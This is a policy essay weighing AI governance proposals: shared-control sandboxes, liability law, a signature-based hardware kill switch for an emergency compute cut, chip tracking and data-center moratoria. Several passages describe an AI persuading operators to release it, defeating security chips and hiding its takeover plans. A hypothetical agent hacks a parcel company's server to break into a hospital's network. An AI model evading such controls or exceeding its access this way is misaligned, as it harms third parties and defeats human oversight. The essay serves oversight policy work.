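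Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, takes the case for openness further than Buterin does. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) regards concentrated power as the greatest risk and wants many companies to use their AIs to check each other's, with open-weight models as a further protection against monopoly. When asked what would change his mind, he described a world in which an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Buterin has thought since 2023 that superintelligence could pose such a risk. So Buterin can't use Naam's argument to defend open weights at every level of capability, and he needs another way to keep one group from owning the most dangerous models.

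He asks what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more opposed to open weights, but still wanted rules that every group could accept. His answer is a "transparent sandbox". Developers would run the most advanced AI in an enclosed environment that outsiders could observe, and would split the model's weights across several jurisdictions so that no single government had a complete copy.

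Splitting a model is technically natural, because large models already run on many chips that each hold part of the weights. Putting the parts far apart would slow the model down. If three sites in different countries each held a third of the model, and a signal took 50 milliseconds to travel from one to the next, each new word or word fragment would need at least 150 milliseconds of travel time, so one user would get fewer than seven a second. But the sites could process many requests at once, so total output wouldn't have to fall nearly as much.

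If the model can't run without all three parts, any of the three governments could veto its use by switching off its own chips. This is a stronger protection than a vote in MAGIC, which the members might be unable to enforce. The arrangement would fail if spies copied the missing parts, or if the governments conspired against everyone else. The sandbox would also fail if a superintelligence persuaded its operators to release it, wherever they kept its weights.

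The sandbox also doesn't stop anyone from building a rival model outside it. Somebody would have to prevent that, so the proposal needs much of the same enforcement as a pause. It is closer to an international monopoly than anything else Buterin has proposed, though several parties would share control. Mowshowitz should prefer it to open weights if the governments could agree on when to switch the model off.

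### What if one developer really is safer?

Buterin's moral test seems to rule out too much. Most people accept that only surgeons may operate, although everybody would like to be trusted. The rule "let the safest developer lead" is just as general, even though it would favor only one company. If Anthropic, for example, really were much safer than its competitors, it isn't obvious why it should give up its advantage because a reckless company could falsely make the same claim.

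Surgeons don't certify themselves, but a developer that follows the rule has to act on its own opinion of who is safest, so in practice the rule becomes "lead if you think you are the safest". If five developers are each 90 percent sure that they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong, so an outsider who knows only that a developer is confident should give it no more than a 20 percent chance of being right. The developer may have better evidence than that, but others have no reason to defer to it unless it can show them the evidence.

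Being safer than a rival also isn't enough to justify racing. Suppose superintelligence would cause a catastrophe 20 percent of the time if a careful developer built it and 40 percent if a careless one did. If the careful developer drops out, the risk is 40 percent. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 30 percent plus whatever the competition adds by making both developers hurry. Racing therefore reduces the risk only if the hurry adds less than 10 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much it adds, so Alexander can reasonably think it is less than that and Buterin that it is more.

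Competition can also make a careful company less careful. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. An outsider who trusted OpenAI because of its rules would therefore have to trust its competitors as well.

Anthropic has a better claim than most to be the careful company of Plan C. But Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly promoting. To halt the training of a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a single federal court that there was an imminent risk and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days. States would lose their own power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin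 isn't sure that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction the following year would be enough for an order.

D/acc supporters should want some protection against arbitrary orders, because a government could use such orders to punish a company it disliked. But a company that asks the world to accept its lead needs to show that others could stop it if it turned out to be wrong, and if Wiblin describes the draft correctly, Anthropic asked for the opposite.

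Independent evaluators working inside the companies could check whether a company follows its own rules and whether its managers overrule the safety staff. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI is allowing them in some form. The evaluators couldn't yet certify that a superintelligence was aligned, for the same reasons that Astra's testers couldn't say whether Astra was safe.

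Verifying that a company has stopped a large training run is much easier than verifying that it is training a superintelligence safely. An inspector can measure the electricity and check the chips without understanding the model. So if outsiders had enough access to confirm that one developer deserved to lead, they would probably have enough to confirm that it had paused, and the case for Plan C over a pause would be weaker. This argument applies only to laboratories that inspectors can enter. An evaluator at Anthropic learns nothing about a laboratory in China, so Alexander can still say that the careful companies need a lead until somebody can inspect the Chinese laboratory too.

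## Why did Buterin prefer legal liability to permission in advance?

If any developer that causes harm must pay for it, outsiders have less need to decide which developer to trust. In January 2025 Buterin asked what regulation he would support if AI was very dangerous and superintelligence might be only five years away. His first answer was legal liability, which lets people build AI without a license but allows victims to sue them afterwards.

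### Who would pay

Buterin considers liability for three groups: users of an AI, deployers who offer it to users as a service, and developers who build it. One company can belong to more than one group, as OpenAI does when it offers its own models through ChatGPT.

Buterin likes user liability best because the user decides exactly what the AI does, whereas the way a developer builds a model often has no clear link to how people use it. Users who are liable for an AI's actions will want one that keeps checking its instructions. User liability should therefore favor tools that extend human thinking over AI that acts on its own for long periods, which he considers the kind most likely to go rogue. He also worries that companies held liable for their customers' actions may keep their models secret, demand identity documents, monitor what people do or refuse to serve whole regions.

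The usual objection to holding users liable is that many are anonymous or couldn't pay for a large accident. Buterin thinks people overstate this, since the average customer of an AI developer can pay and will look for products that are unlikely to get it sued. But he accepts that somebody with money must have a reason to be careful, so he would make deployers and developers liable too.

He describes this as a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they have to use some of it (he suggests 20 percent) for purposes the law sets. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch it and switch it off, so the law can require more of that company than of one that has published its model's weights. A developer might therefore reduce its liability by releasing a model that nobody can then recall. Buterin thinks this problem is manageable because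 the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway.

He also suggests a less familiar idea, which is to hold people liable if they own or operate equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, while doing something catastrophic. Everyone with a server or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure it. This part of the proposal is closest to d/acc because it would improve defenses even if nobody restrained AI.

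None of these rules needs a central gatekeeper. A licensing agency has to predict danger for every developer at once, while a court examines harm that has already happened. The victim can bring the case, and another court may take a different view. Liability also applies however much a model cost to train, so it avoids the problem Buterin saw in California's SB 1047. He admits that it wouldn't reach militaries, and he doesn't want it everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

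### An agent breaks into a hospital

Suppose a drug wholesaler tells an AI agent to find out why a hospital has stopped paying its bills. The wholesaler rents the agent from a software company that sells another company's agent, unaltered, under its own brand. The agent can't log in to the hospital's payment system, so it takes over a badly secured server at a parcel company, uses that server to get into the hospital's network, and corrupts the patient records. The hospital loses $20 million, and a delayed operation leaves a patient permanently injured.

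| Who has to pay | What that party would probably do differently |
|---|---|
| The wholesaler (user) | Give the agent fewer passwords and tools, and make it ask before it tries another way in |
| The software company (deployer) | Run the agent in a restricted environment, record its actions and turn away risky customers |
| The developer | Train the agent to stop when a system refuses it access, test it for hacking and perhaps keep its weights secret |
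| The parcel company (owner of the hijacked server) | Repair the server or disconnect it from the hospital |

Suppose also that a safeguard costs $500,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. It prevents an expected loss of $800,000 a year (4 percent of $20 million), so whoever would have to pay for the accident gains by buying it. If the wholesaler is liable but only the developer can install the safeguard, the wholesaler has to demand it or buy a safer agent elsewhere. That works only if customers can tell which agents are safe.

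The parcel company would probably owe nothing in this case, because Buterin suggests the rule for catastrophes. In a catastrophe, the hospital would also own hijacked equipment, so it might have to compensate other victims. A large hospital could improve its security, but a small one might not be able to afford that or the damages.

Companies also use contracts to shift the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The hospital never signed those terms, so they shouldn't stop it from suing the provider, but the terms may help the provider recover the money from its customer. This resembles the user liability Buterin prefers, except that the provider has less reason to make the agent safe.

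### The largest harms deter least

Liability can't cost a company more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, because bankruptcy limits what it pays. Liability therefore gives the developer a reason to spend up to $100 million a year on removing the risk, a hundredth of what removing it would be worth to society.

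The threat of a lawsuit adds no deterrent against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The company's managers would die too, so they have their own reason to be careful, but only if they believe in the danger. A licensing agency or a pause could stop a manager who wrongly dismisses it, whereas liability leaves the decision to that manager.

Buterin calls both liability and his emergency cut in computing power stopgaps, because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. By then, someone who causes harm with AI may be unable to pay damages and may not fear being taken to court.

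### Weil's near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that compensation would be impossible. He therefore wants courts to charge for that risk in advance by awarding punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, when an AI causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse.

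He would also apply strict liability, so the hospital wouldn't have to show that the developer had been careless. Current American law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, according to his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. But it already applies strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Finally, he wants compulsory insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk he gave in February 2026.

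Suppose there are about 500 accidents like the one at the hospital for every catastrophe costing $10 trillion. To make developers bear the full cost of the catastrophe in advance, courts would have to add $20 billion to the damages for each accident. The developer in the earlier example would have a strong reason to prevent the first accident, because a fifth such award would bankrupt it.

Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If the agent corrupted the records because it misread a date, fixing the error would do little to prevent an AI takeover, so the hospital would get only its $20 million. If the agent broke in because it treated a refusal as an obstacle, the same tendency in a far more capable system could be disastrous, and the developer would owe much more.

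The size of the award depends on how many accidents one expects per catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the estimate were 50,000 instead of 500, the extra payment would fall from $20 billion to $200 million. A judge or jury would have to choose between such estimates, with a company's survival at stake. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation are constitutional. Even $200 million is ten times the hospital's loss, so a $20 billion award would be hard to defend on appeal.

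Developers might also prevent the accidents without removing the danger. The developer in the example could block its agents from hospital networks and still leave them prone to break into other systems. Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate such warning shots while doing little about catastrophic risk. He would therefore base the award heavily on how closely the two risks rise and fall together, which the court would have to estimate as well. A company could settle quietly with the hospital, and then no court would consider the larger risk. His scheme also depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe, so courts would have nothing to punish if an AI behaved well until it could take control.

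Compulsory insurance brings back some of the problems of licensing. If developers need a policy to run a powerful model, an insurer can stop a project by refusing to sell them one. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, so they might refuse a small company and cover a larger rival that can pay more. Competition between insurers would help unless they all depended on the same few firms to share their largest risks. Insurance can't make anyone pay for extinction, but it is still useful for accidents that a policy can cover, because the insurer has its own money at stake and therefore a reason to inspect the safeguards.

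Weil gives liability a larger role than Buterin does. Weil (2024) wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply to three authors who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had helped write the licensing proposal *Frontier AI Regulation*. Weil has the better case for ordinary accidents, since liability makes the company that profits from the risk also pay for it. But for extinction, his plan depends on courts putting roughly the right price on something that has never happened.

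### European law at the end of 2026

The European Union's new rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cover products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely.

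The hospital would gain very little from the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes data and property used only for professional purposes. The hospital would need another claim under national law. The injured patient could sue both the developer and the software company, which counts as a manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own brand. The wholesaler, as a user, would owe nothing under the directive.

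A developer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. This defense could matter a great deal for an AI whose dangerous tendencies no known test can detect. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the liable companies are insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money.

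The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to bring. It withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

### American bills and lawsuits

The U.S. Congress has not passed a general AI liability law. The most developed bill is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would make developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings. They would also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if they had taken all possible care.

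The bill calls both the wholesaler and the software company "deployers". They would normally pay only if they had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This is almost the reverse of Buterin's preference for user liability. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. It counts financial loss as harm, but it lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, so it is unclear whether the hospital could sue on its own behalf. The tracking site PolicyRisk listed no roll-call votes on the bill at the end of August 2026.

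After the summer's attacks by AI agents, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill on hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. One of Hawley's examples is an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room. Under this bill, both the wholesaler and the developer might have to pay. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

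Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI legislation on 2 December. Bills that haven't passed will lapse in January, when a new Congress meets with Democratic majorities in both chambers. For now, the hospital would have to rely mainly on older laws about negligence, defective products and hacking.

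Courts have largely not yet decided how those laws apply to rogue agents, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* A California nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, using a state law on unfair competition. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that an outside group has approved. If the court agreed, the lawsuit would make OpenAI get permission in advance.

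## How would the emergency cut in computing power work?

Buterin's second proposal of January 2025, the soft pause, would let governments cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. This would hold back all AI companies at once, whereas an order from the Florida court stopping OpenAI from developing new models would leave other companies free to continue. Buterin said he would support the soft pause only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability.

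Buterin envisions the cut happening when an AI close to superintelligence starts doing things that could lead to a catastrophe. It would give people time to prepare, and he thinks a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. It might also help people defeat a runaway AI they were already fighting. If the AI had been running a million copies of itself, it would have enough compute left for only 10,000 to 100,000, and Buterin thinks a reduction on that scale could decide whether people manage to stop it. He expects cutting compute to remain effective as methods change, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations.

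In a simple version, which needs no new chip technology, owners would register their AI hardware, officials would check its location, and governments would order owners to switch it off in an emergency. Buterin sees more promise in building an off switch into the hardware, because a government that can give such an order can also exempt its own army.

### Permission that runs out every week

The built-in version relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The scheme would work like this:

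1. Manufacturers put a trusted security chip in every industrial-scale AI machine.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each sign a message saying that machines may run.
3. Every machine obtains the three signatures, and its security chip checks them.
4. If any signature is missing when the week runs out, the machine stops.

The machines stop without new signatures and need no shutdown command, so an AI couldn't keep them running just by blocking messages. It would have to obtain the signatures or defeat the security chip.

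The halt wouldn't be immediate, though. If a body decided to refuse the day after signing, the machines would run for another six days, a long time in the fast-moving fight Buterin imagines. Daily signatures would shorten the wait, but then a one-day breakdown at any of the three bodies could stop the world's data centers.

Consumer hardware would have no such chip. Buterin aims for a cut of 90 to 99 percent rather than 100 partly because he wants to avoid putting spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops, or forcing draconian measures on small countries.

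The switch can stop only the machines that have it. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every year, every new machine has the security chip, and old machines without it stay in use. The share of compute that the signers can stop would pass 90 percent after 3.3 years and 99 percent after 6.6. If superintelligence were five years away and governments spent two of those years negotiating and designing the chip, the signers could stop 87.5 percent of the world's compute by the time it arrived, just short of Buterin's minimum. Governments therefore can't wait for an emergency to start building the switch, although a good register of older machines would help them stop those without the chip.

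### Why every machine gets the same signature

The most contentious question in any shutdown is whose machines get to keep running. Under Buterin's proposal, the three bodies can authorize only all the machines or none of them, because the message they sign doesn't name a machine. A signature that works for a university's cluster also works for an army's, and anyone who has it can copy it to any other machine.

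The signers might still try to cheat by signing in secret and passing the signatures to one favored government. To make this harder, Buterin suggests an optional rule that the machines require mathematical proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly alter. Everyone else could then use the signatures too.

The design addresses much of the fear of favoritism. Buterin complains that export controls on chips rest on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side", and he objects to Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead for the same reason. Because a single signature would cover everyone, a body that wanted to hurt one country would have to stop its own members' machines as well.

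But the design can't affect a machine that never had the security chip. A state that makes its own processors could leave the chip out of those it supplies to its armed forces, or it could tamper with machines it had bought. Buterin proposes random inspections, but military sites are the hardest places to inspect. His target allows some cheating, since a 95 percent cut still counts as a success. Even so, a cheating military could hold much of the compute that remained. If it secretly held 2 percent of the world's compute and the other 3 percent was in laptops, game consoles and old machines, its share of running compute would jump from 2 percent to 40 percent during the pause. Probably nobody else would have a large cluster.

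A switch without exemptions would also cut off beneficial uses of AI. Hospitals that rent AI from a data center would lose it, as would researchers designing vaccines, programmers repairing insecure software, and most people trying to solve alignment. They would have to do their "wartime" work on consumer hardware, because the signers couldn't restore their access without also turning the dangerous machines back on. Governments could exempt machines used for such work, but then somebody would have to decide who qualified, and armies would be among the first to seek exemptions.

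### How many signatures should it take?

Buterin would require all three signatures, so any one body could stop the world's industrial AI hardware by refusing to sign. An alternative is to let the hardware run with signatures from any two. To compare the rules, suppose the three bodies decide independently, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing by mistake in an ordinary year and a 60 percent chance of refusing in a real emergency. These odds are illustrative.

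| Signatures the machines need | Chance of a mistaken halt in a year | Chance of a halt in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9% | 93.6% |
| Any two | 0.12% | 64.8% |
| Any one | 0.0008% | 21.6% |

Under Buterin's rule, the machines keep running only if all three bodies sign, so the chance of a mistaken halt is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent. If two signatures are enough, at least two bodies have to refuse for a halt, and the chance is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12 percent. The same formulas with 60 percent in place of 2 percent give the last column.

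A 5.9 percent chance of a false alarm each year adds up to about 45 percent over ten years, so under Buterin's rule people should expect one sooner or later. With two signatures, the ten-year chance is 1.2 percent, but the two-signature rule fails in more than a third of real emergencies.

Requiring all three signatures instead of two adds about 5.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mistaken halt and 28.8 points to the chance of a halt in an emergency. If an emergency has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the stricter rule is worth having only if a halt in an emergency does at least 20 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. People who expect the emergency to threaten everybody's life will think the rule easily passes that test, especially if the body that made the mistake could correct it within days, but those who expect most alarms to be about ordinary accidents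 will prefer two signatures.

Real signers wouldn't decide independently. If all three always relied on the same intelligence reports and reached the same conclusion, every rule in the table would give a 2 percent chance of a mistaken halt and a 60 percent chance of a justified one. Buterin's rule gains most from bodies that think differently, which is a good reason to include one without military ties.

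The table also covers only honest mistakes. A body could deliberately threaten to withhold its signature until it got money or a change in some unrelated policy. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the body's own members if they depended heavily on AI. A body whose members had few data centers would have much less to lose and might feel entitled to demand a larger share of AI's benefits. Requiring only two signatures would prevent any single body from doing this.

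The pause is supposed to last one or two years, but nothing in the signature scheme sets that limit. The machines restart only when all three bodies sign. Of the possible signing rules, this one makes a halt most likely and also hardest to end, because any one body could extend the pause indefinitely by refusing to sign. Governments would probably start making chips without the switch before they put up with that for long.

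### How much of the hardware exists

Bank cards and phones already contain chips that protect secret keys and check signatures, so Buterin is relying on a known kind of cryptography. Protecting such a chip from the machine's owner is much harder, because the owner can tamper with it in private and may be a government with its own laboratories. Researchers call AI chips "governable" if they can enforce rules about their own use. The simplest form, which only reveals a chip's location, is close to widespread use.

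One way to check a chip's location is to have it exchange signals with a server in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking rules in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for that conversation, since the representatives put nothing in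 writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

Better evidence came around the start of December, when Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already covers more than 100,000 data center chips, and Nvidia also plans to check some sites in person, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The company hasn't said what happens to a customer that refuses. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A soft pause that missed that many chips would leave a lot of compute running.

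The proposed Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips that go abroad. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act wasn't yet law, but Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century.

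The Act would be a weak foundation for a soft pause. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, noticed that under the text a House committee passed in March, "periodic" visits by auditors would count as a security mechanism. Commerce could therefore choose them instead of signals from the chip. Owners who know when the auditors are coming can move smuggled chips elsewhere first. Buterin's proposal has the same vulnerability if its inspections aren't random. The Act also covers only chips that leave the United States or move between or within foreign countries, so it wouldn't produce a list of the chips in American data centers.

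It also would not let anyone switch a chip off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also exempted consumer hardware, as Buterin would.

Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters he would propose rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper license under export controls. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he now plans a bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its license before connecting. This is the nearest thing in American politics to Buterin's switch, and the hardware might be almost the same. But a license for each chip lets the government decide which chips run. It could cut off a smuggler without affecting anyone else, which is the point of the bill, but it could also cut off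 a foreign rival or a company that had displeased the president. A small difference in what the security chip checks would turn a pause for everyone into the favoritism that Buterin designed his scheme to prevent.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia accepts tracking but rejects any switch that could disable its chips. Its 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such controls would help hackers and hostile governments. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for your parking brake in case he decides you shouldn't be driving. It says a kill switch creates a single point of failure, while good security has several layers so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. Nvidia's processors run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as chatbots.

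Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

Nvidia has money at stake, and a former congressional staff member quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* called the company the biggest opponent of the Chip Security Act. The objection still deserves an answer on its merits.

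Part of Nvidia's objection doesn't apply to Buterin's proposal. The dealer in Nvidia's comparison can target a single driver, which Buterin's switch wouldn't allow. Nvidia also objects mainly to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Everyone would know about Buterin's switch, although an owner who needed AI chips could hardly refuse it. The switch wouldn't let anyone read the owner's data, and most scanners and radar systems should be unaffected if the rule covers only industrial-scale AI machines.

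The worry about a single point of failure is harder to dismiss. If they need all three signatures, an attacker who knocks out any one signer can stop all the machines. Requiring only two signatures would help, but not against a design flaw in the security chip, because every machine would have the same flaw.

The Clipper Chip suggests another way the check could fail. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that people could use the chip's encryption and still keep the government out. Similarly, dishonest owners might find a way around the check and keep their machines running during a pause. Only honest owners would then stop, which would leave the most dangerous people with the most compute.

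### The switch as a chokepoint

The obvious objection from d/acc supporters is that three organizations would hold a veto over a technology that much of the economy depends on. Buterin has warned about such chokepoints for years.

His best defense is that the signers would have little power. They couldn't choose who ran AI or what people did with it, and unlike MAGIC, they would have no superintelligence to use against governments. They would also be of little use to a dictator who wanted to stop everyone else, because they could only stop everyone at once, including the dictator.

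The defense is less convincing about what happens later. Buterin thinks people would resist extending the scheme to consumer hardware because going online once a week for a signature is annoying. But most phones and laptops are online every day, so their owners would never notice. Governments would also have a reason to extend it, because once laptops could do the dangerous work, the switch would become useless unless laptops had it too. Buterin means the soft pause as a stopgap, so he should prefer to let the switch become useless, but the people in charge by then may disagree.

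### Would the signers act in time?

Pause advocates are more likely to complain that the switch does too little. One or two years may be too short, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that even five would be enough. Buterin's claim about wartime effort is plausible for tasks people already understand, such as making more vaccines or fixing known software flaws. It is much less clear that a hundredfold increase in urgency would speed up progress by as much on a problem nobody knows how to solve.

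A cut in compute also becomes less effective as methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a tenth of the original compute could do 90 percent of the work that all of it did at the start, almost cancelling a 90 percent cut. After a 99 percent cut, the remaining compute could do only 9 percent. The cut would probably slow research too. If efficiency improved by 1.3 times a year instead, the remaining tenth could do about 17 percent of the original work after two years. The difference between a 90 and a 99 percent cut therefore matters more than it seems to, and so does whether secret laboratories continue their research.

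The most serious problem is that the signers may not get convincing evidence of danger in time. A halt would deprive hospitals, banks and software companies of AI services within a week, so the signers would want strong evidence before they refused to sign. That evidence may come only once an AI has begun to do serious harm. The summer's attack on Hugging Face was a clear warning, yet it is hard to imagine three international bodies shutting down the world's data centers over it. An AI that planned a takeover would also try to give no warning until the switch could no longer stop it.

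Whether the signers learn of an emergency in time could easily matter more than the choice of rule. If they learned in time only half the time, the chance of stopping an emergency under Buterin's rule would fall from 93.6 percent to 46.8 percent. That is lower than the 64.8 percent chance under the two-signature rule if they always learned in time.

A pause that starts now needs no such signal. Under MIRI's draft agreement, governments would stop the largest training runs before anyone had built a system that could fight back, and people could keep using existing models. The soft pause would leave developers free until the danger was close, then take away almost all AI, including harmless systems people rely on. If the emergency never came, people would have lost very little under the soft pause, while an immediate halt would have deprived them of years of better medicine and other benefits.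 But the switch would be useless if the emergency came without warning, whereas an immediate halt might have prevented the emergency.

People's choice between the two therefore depends largely on whether they expect a warning. Buterin thinks there may be one, and that delay does a lot of harm. Pause advocates doubt that signs of danger will be clear enough for governments to act on. Recent experience with AI agents partly supports them, but it also shows that systems well short of superintelligence can misbehave openly, which is the kind of warning Buterin hopes for.

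Governments could adopt both a pause and an emergency cut in computing power. A register of chips, location checks and regular inspections would support either plan, and a coalition that had already halted large training runs could keep the emergency cut in reserve in case someone cheated. By November 2026, in his answer to Senator Bernie Sanders, Buterin had come to favor slower growth of data centers, which can begin before any emergency.

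## What would delay cost, and why did Buterin come to favor slower data-center growth?

Slower data-center growth deprives people of whatever benefits the extra AI would have brought, even if no emergency ever comes. In his 2023 essay, Buterin called the costs of even a decade of delay in technology "incredibly high". He used a chart of life expectancy since 1900 in eight countries and Africa as a whole to show that the gains from better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure outweigh even the losses from the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward. He expects future gains to be larger still, and thinks ending aging may seem no more utopian now than putting a computer in almost everything did in 1945.

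Global life expectancy at birth rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023, a gain of roughly four months per year. At that pace, a ten-year halt in all technology would leave life expectancy about 3.3 years lower than it would otherwise have been.

Almost none of the gain on the chart came from AI, so we can learn little from it about a halt in AI alone. Cities would still build sewers and companies would still develop vaccines, with the help of existing AI. People would lose only the extra progress from better AI. If better AI made health improve 30 percent faster, a ten-year delay would mean losing about one year of life expectancy, and if it doubled the pace, the loss would be the full 3.3 years. The 2023 argument is therefore strong against slowing technology in general, but its strength against slowing AI depends on a forecast of what AI will do.

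### From the switch to the slowdown

Buterin had doubts about giant computing projects long before he endorsed a slowdown. When Sam Altman was seeking $7 trillion for AI chips, Buterin said Altman shouldn't get it, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says Sam Altman should not get $7 trillion funding*. Buterin preferred open models that run on consumer hardware.

On 17 December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on the data centers behind what he called an "unregulated sprint to develop and deploy AI". He wanted to give democracy time to catch up and to spread the benefits beyond the richest 1 percent. Buterin replied with a list of arguments on both sides, which energy001's *Vitalik* (2026) partly reproduces, though the headline of *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data* (Basu, 2025) makes his reply sound like a rejection. His first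 argument in favor was "slowdown gud". He also liked the idea of treating giant clusters differently from consumer hardware, since that could make AI development slower and more decentralized.

Buterin argued against the moratorium because companies could easily get around it, for instance by splitting up a large data center or building in a more lenient country (*Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions to Cut AI Energy Use*, 2025). He also thought it more useful to prepare the "pause button", his emergency cut in compute, for a more critical moment.

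By February 2026, Buterin was more favorable to slowing data-center growth. Coinlive reports that he was open to "anti-data-center populism" if it led to limits on the supply of industrial-grade hardware, which he considered a practical and non-dystopian way to delay AGI. He thought that keeping data centers out of densely populated areas would barely change the timeline, because companies can build elsewhere, but that limiting the hardware itself might reduce computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 if nothing else changed, or 100 to 10,000 compared with a future in which chips kept improving. These rough guesses explain why he cared more about chips than about where data centers were built. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that he also rejected "undifferentiated acceleration" toward AGI in a post that month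 about Ethereum and AI.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the moratorium into a bill on 25 March. According to Daly's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), it would pause new data centers in the United States until national safeguards protect workers, consumers and the environment. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), calls this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". That overstates the effect of halting construction, since companies could keep training models in existing data centers.

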